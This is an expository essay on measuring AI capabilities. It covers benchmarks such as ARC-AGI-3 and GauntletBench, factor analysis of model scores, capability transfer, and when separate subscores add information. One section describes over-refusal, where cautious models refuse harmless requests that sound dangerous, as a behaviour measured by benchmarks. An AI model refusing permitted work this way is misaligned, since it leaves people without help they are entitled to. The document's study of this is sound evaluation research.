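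ARC-AGI-3 shows both the value and the limits of a hidden test. Its 135 game-like environments are divided into public, semi-private and fully private sets, according to the blogger ddxgz's post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The trade publication R&D World reports that every frontier system scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Because some games are hidden, memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation for so much progress. But developers can practise on the public games, so the scores don't show whether a system has a general ability to learn unfamiliar rules or is only skilled at this type of game.

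### GauntletBench and unfamiliar professional software

*Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) introduced GauntletBench to test agents in applications that other benchmarks rarely cover. Its 100 tasks are split evenly among five web applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The tasks depend heavily on vision and focus on three capabilities, which the team calls temporal perception, graphical understanding and 3D reasoning. The best agent succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with more than 80% for people without professional expertise.

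Agents can also score low because tasks are ambiguous or impossible, which is partly why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends human baselines. Here, the human result shows that most of the tasks are feasible and don't require professional training. Agents can still outperform humans, as GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 shows.

With 100 tasks, the standard error of the 19.1% would be about 3.9 points if the application made no difference, and about 6.7 points if the standard deviation between applications were 12 points. Both are small compared with the gap of more than 60 points between the best agent and people, so that gap is secure for the agents tested. A five-point difference between two agents would be much less secure, and 20 tasks per application are too few to rank agents reliably within each one.

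It is harder to say why the agents failed, because GauntletBench differs from a typical web benchmark in its applications, the capabilities it tests and its difficulty. An agent might fail in the 3D modeller because the software is new to it, or because it can't judge depth in any software. To separate these explanations, a tester could add simple form-filling tasks in the 3D modeller and depth-judging tasks in a familiar application. Failing the depth tasks in both applications but completing the forms would suggest that the agent can't judge depth, while failing only in the modeller would suggest that the software is the problem.

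Other tests from the same period suggest that agents struggled with complex software more generally. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best results on both *Workflow-GYM*, a set of 338 long computer tasks from professional fields, where it averaged 30.67, and WebArena-Pro, where it reached 37.0%. The tests differ so much in scoring and difficulty that the gap between these results and GauntletBench's 19.1% can't measure the effect of unfamiliarity.

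No newer GauntletBench scores appear to be public, and the June result is probably out of date. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Newer models may therefore do much better in GauntletBench's applications too. But now that the benchmark is public, developers can also build training environments around video-editing and circuit-design software. A high score from a future agent would be better evidence of generalisation if the testers had kept a sixth application private.

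## Whether differently named capabilities can be told apart in the scores

GauntletBench tests three capabilities under separate names, but they may not be separate abilities. If the agents that do well at one always do well at the others, the three columns of scores contain little more information than one.

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They check that tests of the same capability agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other capabilities (discriminant validity). Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a geography quiz, there is no good reason to credit the model with mathematical ability rather than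 a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues looked for both patterns in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 language models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure, which gave four capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the top models from the middling ones, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on whether models followed the answer format, which left 48. Every task called for a single response, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

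Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. Benchmarks of the same capability correlated fairly well, but except for summarisation, which did stand apart, their average correlation was no higher than that between benchmarks of different capabilities, with a difference that rounds to zero. Safety benchmarks often correlated poorly even with others for the same concept, and their average correlation within each concept was 0.29 lower than for capabilities. The team does not take this as proof of bad tests, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate.

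Rankings ignore which questions a model got right, so the team ran a second test on individual answers. It uses a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks, and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They then predicted a fifth of the answers, which they had hidden. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A guess gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The quantity of interest is

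ΔAUC = AUC(two abilities) − AUC(one shared ability),

which should be clearly positive if the two benchmarks measure different things.

| Pair of benchmarks | Mean ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Giving each model separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge improved the predictions by only 0.011, slightly less than giving it separate abilities for two benchmarks that are both meant to measure reasoning. On this evidence, the two reasoning benchmarks differ from each other at least as much as reasoning differs from knowledge.

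The result depends on which models are compared. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the largest will outscore the smallest on almost any test, whatever skills it requires. A company choosing between three leading agents is comparing systems much closer in strength, where differences between reasoning and knowledge could matter more. Desai and colleagues repeated the rank comparison separately for older and newer models and got the same result, but each group probably still mixed weak models with strong ones. They acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general strength before comparing concepts.

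### When scores follow the format

Scores on different tests can also correlate because the tests present and mark questions in the same way. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues estimated how much the correlation between two benchmarks depends on a shared concept and how much on a shared format. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers marked by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks marked by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

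These figures are hard to interpret on their own because the benchmarks' formats vary with the concepts they test. For example, language models grade most of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning ones. Two narrower comparisons are more convincing. One refusal benchmark has a multiple-choice version, and its ranking of models was closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from the free-answer refusal tests. Among the bias benchmarks, gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations. A shared harness could have the same effect on agents, making their coding and search scores more alike than the underlying abilities are.

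A test's name can also misdescribe what it measures. BBQ is a social bias benchmark that developers often report when they release a model, sometimes as their only measure of bias. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons carelessly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score just by improving its reasoning.

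Refusal and over-refusal can be told apart in the scores. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Higher is better on both, and the average correlation between them was −0.42. Differences in format cannot explain this negative correlation, because several of the benchmarks come in matching pairs, with the same judge marking responses to the harmful and harmless requests.

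The two scores may still reflect one underlying trait. A more cautious model refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless, which raises its score on one test and lowers it on the other. The one-ability formula cannot represent such a trait, which may account for some of the large ΔAUC. But a correlation of −0.42 is far from −1, so models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Averaging the two scores would hide how a model does on each test, which users need to know.

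### Factor analysis on a small table

Forty-eight benchmarks make 1,128 pairs, too many to inspect one by one. Factor analysis estimates where a set of scores lies between two extremes. In the first, every benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the rest, which *AI Cartography* (2026) describes as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. At the other extreme, a single ability accounts for everything the scores have in common.

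It describes the scores with a few underlying quantities called factors. When one of them accounts statistically for much of the correlation among many scores, it is called a common factor. The basic model is

x = Lf + e,

where x lists an agent's scores, f gives its level on each factor, and L contains the loadings, which state how strongly each test depends on each factor. The remainder, e, is whatever is peculiar to one test, including measurement error.

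Suppose that many agents take four tests, and their scores have these correlations:

| | Coding | Search | Planning A | Planning B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Search | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Planning A | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Planning B | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 1 |

If a single factor were responsible, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings. That makes it possible to work out the loadings from three tests. For coding,

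λ² = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81, so λ = 0.9.

The same method gives loadings of 0.8 for search and 0.7 for Planning A. Coding has a loading of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.54 with Planning B, so Planning B's loading must be 0.6 (0.54 / 0.9).

For the last pair, the two planning tests, the factor predicts a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, but the table has 0.70. The planning tests share something that coding and search lack. A second factor can account for the extra 0.28 if each planning test has a loading of √0.28, or about 0.53, on it. Statistical software estimates all the loadings together and allows for chance, but the reasoning is the same.

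A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. The general factor explains 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of the variance in the four tests, or 57.5% on average. The planning factor explains another 14%. Together they explain 71.5%, which is the common variance, and the general factor accounts for about 80% of it. Some published studies report a factor's share of the total variance and others its share of the common variance, so their percentages are easy to misread.

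An analyst must also decide how many factors to keep, usually by looking at their eigenvalues. These measure how much variance each successive combination of tests captures, in units of one test's variance. The two largest in this table are about 2.8 and 0.6. The common Kaiser rule keeps only factors with eigenvalues above 1, which here leaves one. The table was built to include a separate planning ability, but the rule does not detect it because only two of the four tests depend on it.

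### From three factors to one

The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain it. Two early studies looked for similar underlying factors in language models' scores, and Kearns summarises both. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The factors were correlated, and comprehension rose strongly with model size. The statistical fit was poor, which they attributed to the small sample.

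In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed test scores from 591 models. They expected to find abilities like those in theories of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and reading, but could not fit the scores acceptably with those abilities. They got an acceptable fit with a general factor behind every test, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

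Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed a newer group of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explains 75% of the total variance. That percentage is the average of the squared loadings, which range from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The two benchmarks that test agents have loadings of 0.834 (Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line) and 0.818 (τ-Bench, a test of customer service with tools).

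The factor therefore explains about 70% of the variance in Terminal-Bench scores. The other 30% could be noise or skill at command-line work that the other tests don't measure. Factor analysis of one set of scores can't distinguish the two, because it puts both into e.

A large factor within one subject does not by itself show a distinct capability, because the factor might reflect general capability. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor explains 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six domains of creativity. This is strong convergence, and the researchers separately tested whether the factor was general capability rather than creativity.

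### Taking out model size

Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected the number of parameters in a model. Across 4,395 open models and 19 multiple-choice tasks, which ranged from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the estimated effect of model size on each task's score. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains among models of the same size.

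Kearns also compared several five-factor models. In the simplest one, the largest factor explained 72% of the common variance. Kearns's preferred version includes model size and rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits at 0% and 100%. Its three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. According to Kearns, the dominant factor in the simplest model was a proxy for size, and the preferred version removes it.

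The comparison does not support that reading very well. Rescaling the scores without including model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling broke up the dominant factor. The new factors also still rise with model size. Kearns's result is therefore better evidence that the apparent number of abilities depends on how scores are expressed. For example, an analysis can find one big factor or two depending on whether it counts a step from 90% to 95% as small or large.

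### Why the number of factors varies

Zhu found one factor in the scores of 96 configurations of leading models on twelve benchmarks, and the average correlation between the benchmarks was 0.79. The four benchmarks that represent paid professional work or work with tools correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other, and they formed no separate factor, even after Zhu adjusted for release date. Zhu points out that Maimon and colleagues, also in 2026, found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

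| Study | Models | Tests | How the number was chosen | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of structures proposed in advance | 2 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a variance threshold | 8 |
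| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random scores for the same number of models and tests would produce. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor with an eigenvalue above 1, whatever the size of the data. That threshold equals 8.3% of the variance with 12 tests but only 2.3% with 44. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tests would have a largest eigenvalue above 3, so Kaiser's rule would find several factors in noise. The eight factors may still be real, but the count alone is weak evidence that they are.

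The choice of tests matters just as much, because an analysis can find a factor for planning only if it includes several planning tests. A set of 44 benchmarks is more likely than a set of ten to include several of the same kind. The choice of models also matters, because a group that runs from very weak to very strong models will have a large general factor almost regardless of the tests.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the general component is now shrinking. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. If this held up, separate scores would be getting more informative. But the earlier group contained only eight models and the later group four. Random scores for four models on four tests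 would typically give a first component that explains around 60% of the variance, so the later figure is hardly distinguishable from chance. Krakauer accepts that four models cannot confirm a change in structure.

### Why scores can rise together without transfer

A strong common factor helps with score prediction, but it can arise without any transfer at all. Suppose that practice in each subject helps only in that subject, and that every developer trains every new model on all of them. Write the score of model i in subject k as

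S_ik = E_i + u_ik,

where E_i is the effect of the overall amount of training and u_ik is the effect of giving that subject more or less attention than the rest. If E varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points and u with one of 5 points, the correlation between any two subjects is

10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.80.

That correlation is about the average in Zhu's data. A factor analysis would show one dominant factor, even though extra coding practice would not improve bookkeeping.

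Scores can also hide transfer between capabilities. Suppose each developer has 100 hours of training to divide between coding and bookkeeping, and each hour adds one point in its own subject and half a point in the other. A developer who spends c hours on coding gets a coding score of 50 + c/2 and a bookkeeping score of 100 − c/2. The correlation across developers is −1, so it looks as if improving one capability worsens the other, even though each hour of coding training adds half a point to the bookkeeping score.

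Psychologists have argued about the same gap between correlation and cause for more than a century. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity, which is well established in people, from g as a single capacity that causes the regularity, which is disputed. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests would also correlate if each drew on many small, independent skills and shared some of them with other tests. Later theorists proposed that developing one ability helps develop others. Language models' scores also correlate because the models learn from overlapping collections of web text, each is built to improve on its predecessors, and developers work towards well-known benchmarks.

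Several of these explanations can produce the same correlation of 0.80 while implying very different things about transfer.

| Explanation | How a correlation of 0.80 could arise | What extra coding practice does for bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | Both tests have loadings of 0.89 on it | Helps if the practice raises the shared ability, not if it raises only coding |
| Many small skills | Each task draws at random on 80% of the same skills | Gives about 80% of the coding gain, if practice improves every skill that coding uses equally |
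| Abilities that help one another | Gains spread between subjects during training | Helps |
| More training in every subject | Overall training varies much more than emphasis | Nothing |

### What would separate the explanations

More scores from finished models would not settle the question, because the amounts of training in different subjects rise together. Let x_A and x_B be the amounts of training in coding and bookkeeping. A simple model of the bookkeeping score is

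S_B = a + b·x_B + t·x_A,

where t is the transfer from coding. If every developer raises x_A whenever it raises x_B, nobody can tell from the results how much of the improvement belongs to b and how much to t. Outsiders usually don't know x_A and x_B anyway. An experimenter who trained many copies of one model and set the two amounts independently at random could estimate t directly.

Transfer matrices are a small version of this experiment, and the gains they show in other environments are mostly weak. That counts against the idea that practice at any one task raises a powerful shared ability. But those experiments add a little training to models that have already learned from a vast amount of text, and transfer between subjects may have happened mostly during that earlier stage. To test this, researchers would have to change the original training data, for example by removing most of the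 code, and measure the effect on other subjects. This would cost far more than a few extra rounds of reinforcement learning.

An easier approach is to use tests that developers are unlikely to have trained for. If a shared ability underlies the scores, models that are stronger in general should also do better on these tests. But general strength should predict little about how well a model does on them if scores rise together only because developers train models on every subject.

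Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. They adapted three psychological tests for language models: completing a pattern of symbols, finding tokens hidden in boxes without searching the same box twice, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on eleven standard benchmarks. Separate training in each subject is an unlikely explanation, since few developers would have a reason to train a model to find hidden tokens.

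The image version of the pattern test was an exception, with scores that had a correlation of only 0.09 with the general average. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, and the 95% intervals run from about 0.50 to 0.97 for the overall correlation and from about −0.57 to 0.68 for the image test. Still, the contrast suggests that a general factor found in text benchmarks may not extend to tasks that depend on vision, which include much of what agents do on a screen.

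Other findings also suggest a shared ability. Studies of different models and benchmarks repeatedly find positive correlations between tests, and Kearns found that these correlations remain after adjusting for model size. Larger networks also seem to learn most subjects better, since larger models in a single family tend to beat smaller ones at nearly everything, even when their training was similar. Differences in what developers chose to teach therefore cannot fully explain the correlations.

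However, that last argument supports a general capacity to learn, which does not require transfer. A larger model may learn more from both its coding data and its accounting data without training in one skill improving the other. In that case, a developer could improve the model's bookkeeping by making it larger or training it on accounting tasks, but not by adding more code.

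## When a separate score adds information to the overall one

Even if one factor accounts for most of the differences between agents, a separate score may be worth reporting. Suppose a tester publishes scores for coding, search, planning and tool use, and their total. The coding score comes from a quarter of the questions, so it is noisier than the total, but three-quarters of the total measures something other than coding. A reader who cares about coding should use whichever score better estimates how well each agent codes.

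Exam boards face the same choice about whether to report a mark for each subject. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, the statistician Haberman (2005) proposed a way to decide.

### Haberman's test

An agent's true score is its score without random error. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation, within a stated group of agents, that comes from differences in true scores and not from measurement error. Write s for the observed coding score, s_t for the true coding score, and x for the observed total. By Haberman's test, the coding score adds value if

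Var(s_t) / Var(s) > ρ²(s_t, x).

The left side is the reliability of the coding score, which equals the squared correlation between s_t and s. The right side is the squared correlation between the true coding score and the observed total. Each side is the share of the variance in true coding scores that a linear estimate from that observed score would explain, so the larger side shows which observed score predicts the true coding score better. In more practical terms, Feinberg and Wainer (2014) say in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* that a part score has value if it predicts the result of another, equivalent test of the same part better than the total does.

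Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, break the right side into two pieces:

ρ²(s_t, x) = ρ²(s_t, x_t) × ρ²(x_t, x),

where x_t is the true total. The last term is the reliability of the total. The total therefore beats the part when it is reliable and measures nearly the same thing.

For a worked example, take four equal parts, each with an observed variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.80. Each part then has a true variance of 0.80 and an error variance of 0.20. Let c be the correlation between the true scores of any two parts, and assume that their errors are independent. The true coding score has a covariance of 0.80(1 + 3c) with the total, and the total has a variance of 3.20(1 + 3c) + 0.80. Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives

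ρ²(s_t, x) = (1 + 3c)² / (4(1 + 3c) + 1).

With c = 0.95, this is 3.85² / 16.4, or 0.90. The table gives the share of the differences in true coding scores that each estimate recovers.

| Reliability of each part | True correlation between parts | Part alone | Total alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | **0.90** | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.80** | 0.64 | 0.83 |
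| 0.98 | 0.95 | **0.98** | 0.96 | 0.98 |

In the top row, the total is a better guide to how well an agent codes than the coding score is. The coding score would be the better guide if the correlation between the parts were below about 0.81. In the last row, the parts are as strongly correlated as in the top row, but the coding score is the better guide because it contains so little noise. A tester can reduce the noise by adding questions. *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores* (Wedman and Lyrén, 2015) describes an index of how much longer a part would have to be for its reliability to match what the total achieves. In the top row, the coding part would need about 2.35 times as many questions.

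The last column shows the best weighted average of the part and the total, which Haberman also considered. It never does worse than either alone, and it helps most near the break-even point. But it is harder to explain to readers, because an agent's reported coding score would rise when its search results improved.

A high correlation between parts therefore does not by itself rule out separate scores. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found an average correlation of 0.95 between the 14 subject scores of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with about 12,000 questions. If each subject score had a reliability of 0.98, it would still pass Haberman's test, but by a margin of roughly 0.98 to 0.97, which would hardly change anyone's opinion of a model.

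### Why most exam subscores fail

*When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?* (Sinharay, 2010) applied the test to data from real exams. According to a summary by Sinharay and colleagues, 16 of the 25 exams had no part score with added value, although several of those exams reported part scores to candidates. In the other nine, the parts averaged at least 24 questions, and only some of the part scores had added value. Sinharay's simulations suggested that a part needs about 20 questions and a true correlation with the other parts below about 0.85 for its score to have added value.

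One of the exams that Sinharay and colleagues examine is for future primary-school teachers and has four parts of 30 questions each.

| Part | Reliability of the part | Share recovered by the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | **0.85** | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics score adds information to the total. An imaginary candidate scores 12 points in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a nearly average total. Her true level in mathematics is estimated at 13.1 points from her mathematics score and 18.3 from her total. The weighted average gives 14.4, which is much closer to the first estimate because the mathematics score predicts her true level better.

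Sinharay and colleagues also made three short versions of the exam, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. They picked out 373 candidates who looked weak in mathematics and strong in science on one version. On the other two, only about half of these candidates scored higher in science than in mathematics. Part of this reversal comes from the mathematics questions being easier, but a direct comparison also showed that the short science scores predicted science performance less well than the totals did. Science scores on one version had a correlation of 0.42 with science scores on another, and of 0.50 with the other version's total.

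A separate score based on many questions doesn't always add information to the total. In a school test with 55 vocabulary questions and 18 comprehension questions, the vocabulary score had a reliability of 0.85, but the total did slightly better, at 0.87. Vocabulary made up so much of the test that the total measured almost the same thing with slightly less noise. Distinctness matters more in Feinberg and Wainer's example of an exam for doctors in training. One part had a true correlation of only 0.41 with the rest of the exam, and its reliability of 0.86 was almost twice the total's figure. Another part had a correlation of 0.97 with the rest, and its reliability of 0.73 was lower than the total's figure of 0.89.

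Scores for broad groupings add information to the overall score more often than scores for narrow ones. According to Wedman and Lyrén, Haberman found that both main sections of the 2002 SAT, an American college admission test, had added value, while none of the smaller subtests did. In their own study of another admission test, Wedman and Lyrén found that the quantitative and verbal sections had added value under every method they tried, while the number of subtests with added value ranged from almost all to none, depending on the method.

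AI benchmarks have some advantages over these exams. They often have hundreds of questions, and the models tested differ greatly in strength. Many agent tests also award partial credit, and Gorney and Sinharay (2024), in *Added Value of Subscores for Tests With Polytomous Items*, found that part scores add value more often on tests that do. But thousands of candidates took the teachers' exam, while an AI leaderboard may have complete results for only about a hundred models. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method uses estimates from a sample without allowing for chance. With 96 models, an estimated correlation of 0.81 has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, which could turn a pass into a fail in the four-part example. Sinharay (2019) added significance tests to the method to account for chance.

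### Wide fields and close rivals

The reliability of a score depends on the agents in the comparison as well as on the test. If scores have a measurement error of 2 points and the observed scores have a standard deviation of 20, the reliability is

1 − 2²/20² = 0.99.

Among closely matched agents whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the same test has a reliability of 1 − 2²/3², or about 0.56. The questions are the same, but the 2-point error is now large compared with the differences the tester wants to detect. Many tests have a larger error than that. For example, the invented agent's score of 78% on 200 coding questions has a standard error of about 2.9 points, which would give a reliability of about 0.05 among these agents.

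This can reverse the result of Haberman's test. The table returns to four equal parts, each with an error of 2 points.

| Agents in the comparison | True correlation between parts | Part alone | Total alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide field, spread of 20 points | 0.80 | **0.99** | 0.85 |
| Close rivals, spread of 3 points | 0.80 | 0.56 | **0.69** |
| Close rivals with different specialities, spread of 3 points | 0.40 | **0.56** | 0.40 |

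A leaderboard could therefore show that coding scores have added value across all models, even though a company choosing among the best three would do better to use the total. The total isn't always the better choice for that company, as the last row shows. If the leading developers have specialised, the total predicts coding ability poorly, and even a noisy coding score predicts it better.

Correlations between real benchmarks can change a great deal depending on which models are included. Sha and Zhao compared MATH, a mathematics benchmark, with MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The correlation was about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188 better-known models. They attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes. But after they adjusted for size, the correlation was still positive in the full group and negative in the smaller one, so something else about which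 models were in the smaller group must also matter. They suggest selection or differences in training.

Readers can also mistake a low reliability coefficient for a fault in the judge when it comes from the set of answers being marked. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a standard coefficient of 0.5223 when Claude Haiku 4.5 marked a set of answers, and 0.5231 with reference marks that contained no scoring errors. A better judge could therefore hardly have raised the coefficient.

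For agents, reliability also depends on whether the reader wants to compare models or complete systems. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. When they ranked fixed combinations of model and harness, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. When they ranked the models alone, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. A model that does well only in one harness is a good find for a customer who will use that harness, but for someone comparing models the advantage counts as error. With n_i tasks and n_a harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

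V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_i + V_MH/n_a + V_e/(n_i n_a)),

where V_M is the variance between models, V_MT and V_MH measure how much a model's relative performance depends on the task and on the harness, and V_e is the remaining noise. More tasks shrink every error term except V_MH/n_a. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough, because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

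With very few models, estimates of reliability may be too imprecise to show much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested a handful of frontier models on four safety benchmarks in four harnesses and estimated the reliability of their overall ranking at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another. If that pattern is real, the separate safety scores are more useful than their average, which has low estimated reliability.

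### Zhu's structural and predictive tests

Haberman's test requires knowing the reliability of every score, which AI leaderboards rarely publish. Zhu instead used two tests that need only the scores and the models' release dates. The data come from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same harness. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Zhu kept the 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks that met minimum levels of coverage. The main results use the 96 configurations that have scores on all twelve benchmarks.

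Zhu calls the four benchmarks of professional work and tool use "economic": GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which tests multi-step banking procedures. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their pass marks before collecting the data.

#### No separate economic factor

The factor analysis found only one factor in these scores, both before and after adjusting for release date, and so found no separate economic capability. In the unadjusted scores, the largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above the parallel-analysis threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57.

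Newer models are generally better, so Zhu estimated the effect of release date on each benchmark, subtracted it, and analysed what was left. Zhu extracted three factors before and after this adjustment, although parallel analysis supported only one. The largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points just missed the pass mark of 15, and Zhu reported it as a failure. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so adjusting for release date may not have changed the share at all. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

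In the three-factor analysis of the adjusted scores, all four economic benchmarks depended mainly on the same factor, with loadings between 0.50 and 1.01. Zhu treats this result as exploratory. The label "economic" fits the factor loosely, because other tests also depended on it. A harder command-line test that Zhu had classed as scientific coding had a loading of 0.82, and a general knowledge test had a loading of 0.69, higher than those of two economic benchmarks.

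#### Better predictions from several factors

Zhu's predictive test compared two ways of estimating a hidden benchmark's scores from the other eleven. One used only the average of those eleven scores. The other used three factors, which allow for different strengths. Zhu recalculated the factors each time so that the hidden scores could not influence them.

The method was ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. The average alone explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The error fell by 0.037 squared standard deviations of the target benchmark (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error that the average had left.

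| Hidden benchmark | Reduction in squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

The result was nearly the same with one configuration per model, and it held with anywhere from two to five factors. There was also an average gain of 0.048 on the eight other benchmarks, so a single average score loses some information about every kind of test, not only tests of economic work.

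The result also depended on the forecasting method. Elastic net, another linear method, gave almost the same gain as ridge regression. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the three factors did worse than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks. The squared error rose by 0.23 with random forests, roughly doubling, and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu's plan had not specified a method, so the positive result depends on a choice made later. That choice was reasonable, because ridge regression had the lowest errors with either kind of input. The tree methods may also explain the reversal more than the benchmarks do. A linear method can add the three factors back together into a measure of general strength, while trees have to approximate that sum in steps, which is difficult with fewer than 80 models to learn from.

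A narrower explanation for the gain is that some benchmarks closely resemble one of the other eleven. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, the harder command-line test remained, and when Zhu hid τ³-Banking, τ²-Bench remained. Three factors can give a similar benchmark more weight than a plain average does. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks together would have been a stricter test.

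#### How both verdicts can hold

The structural test is much harder to pass. To count as a factor, a pattern must stand out from the noise in a table of 96 configurations and twelve benchmarks. The pattern behind the eigenvalue of 0.91 accounts for less than 8% of the total variance, so it fails. A small pattern can still improve predictions slightly for many models, and that consistency is enough to keep the interval for the error reduction above zero. A benchmark can therefore fail the structural test and still measure something the others don't.

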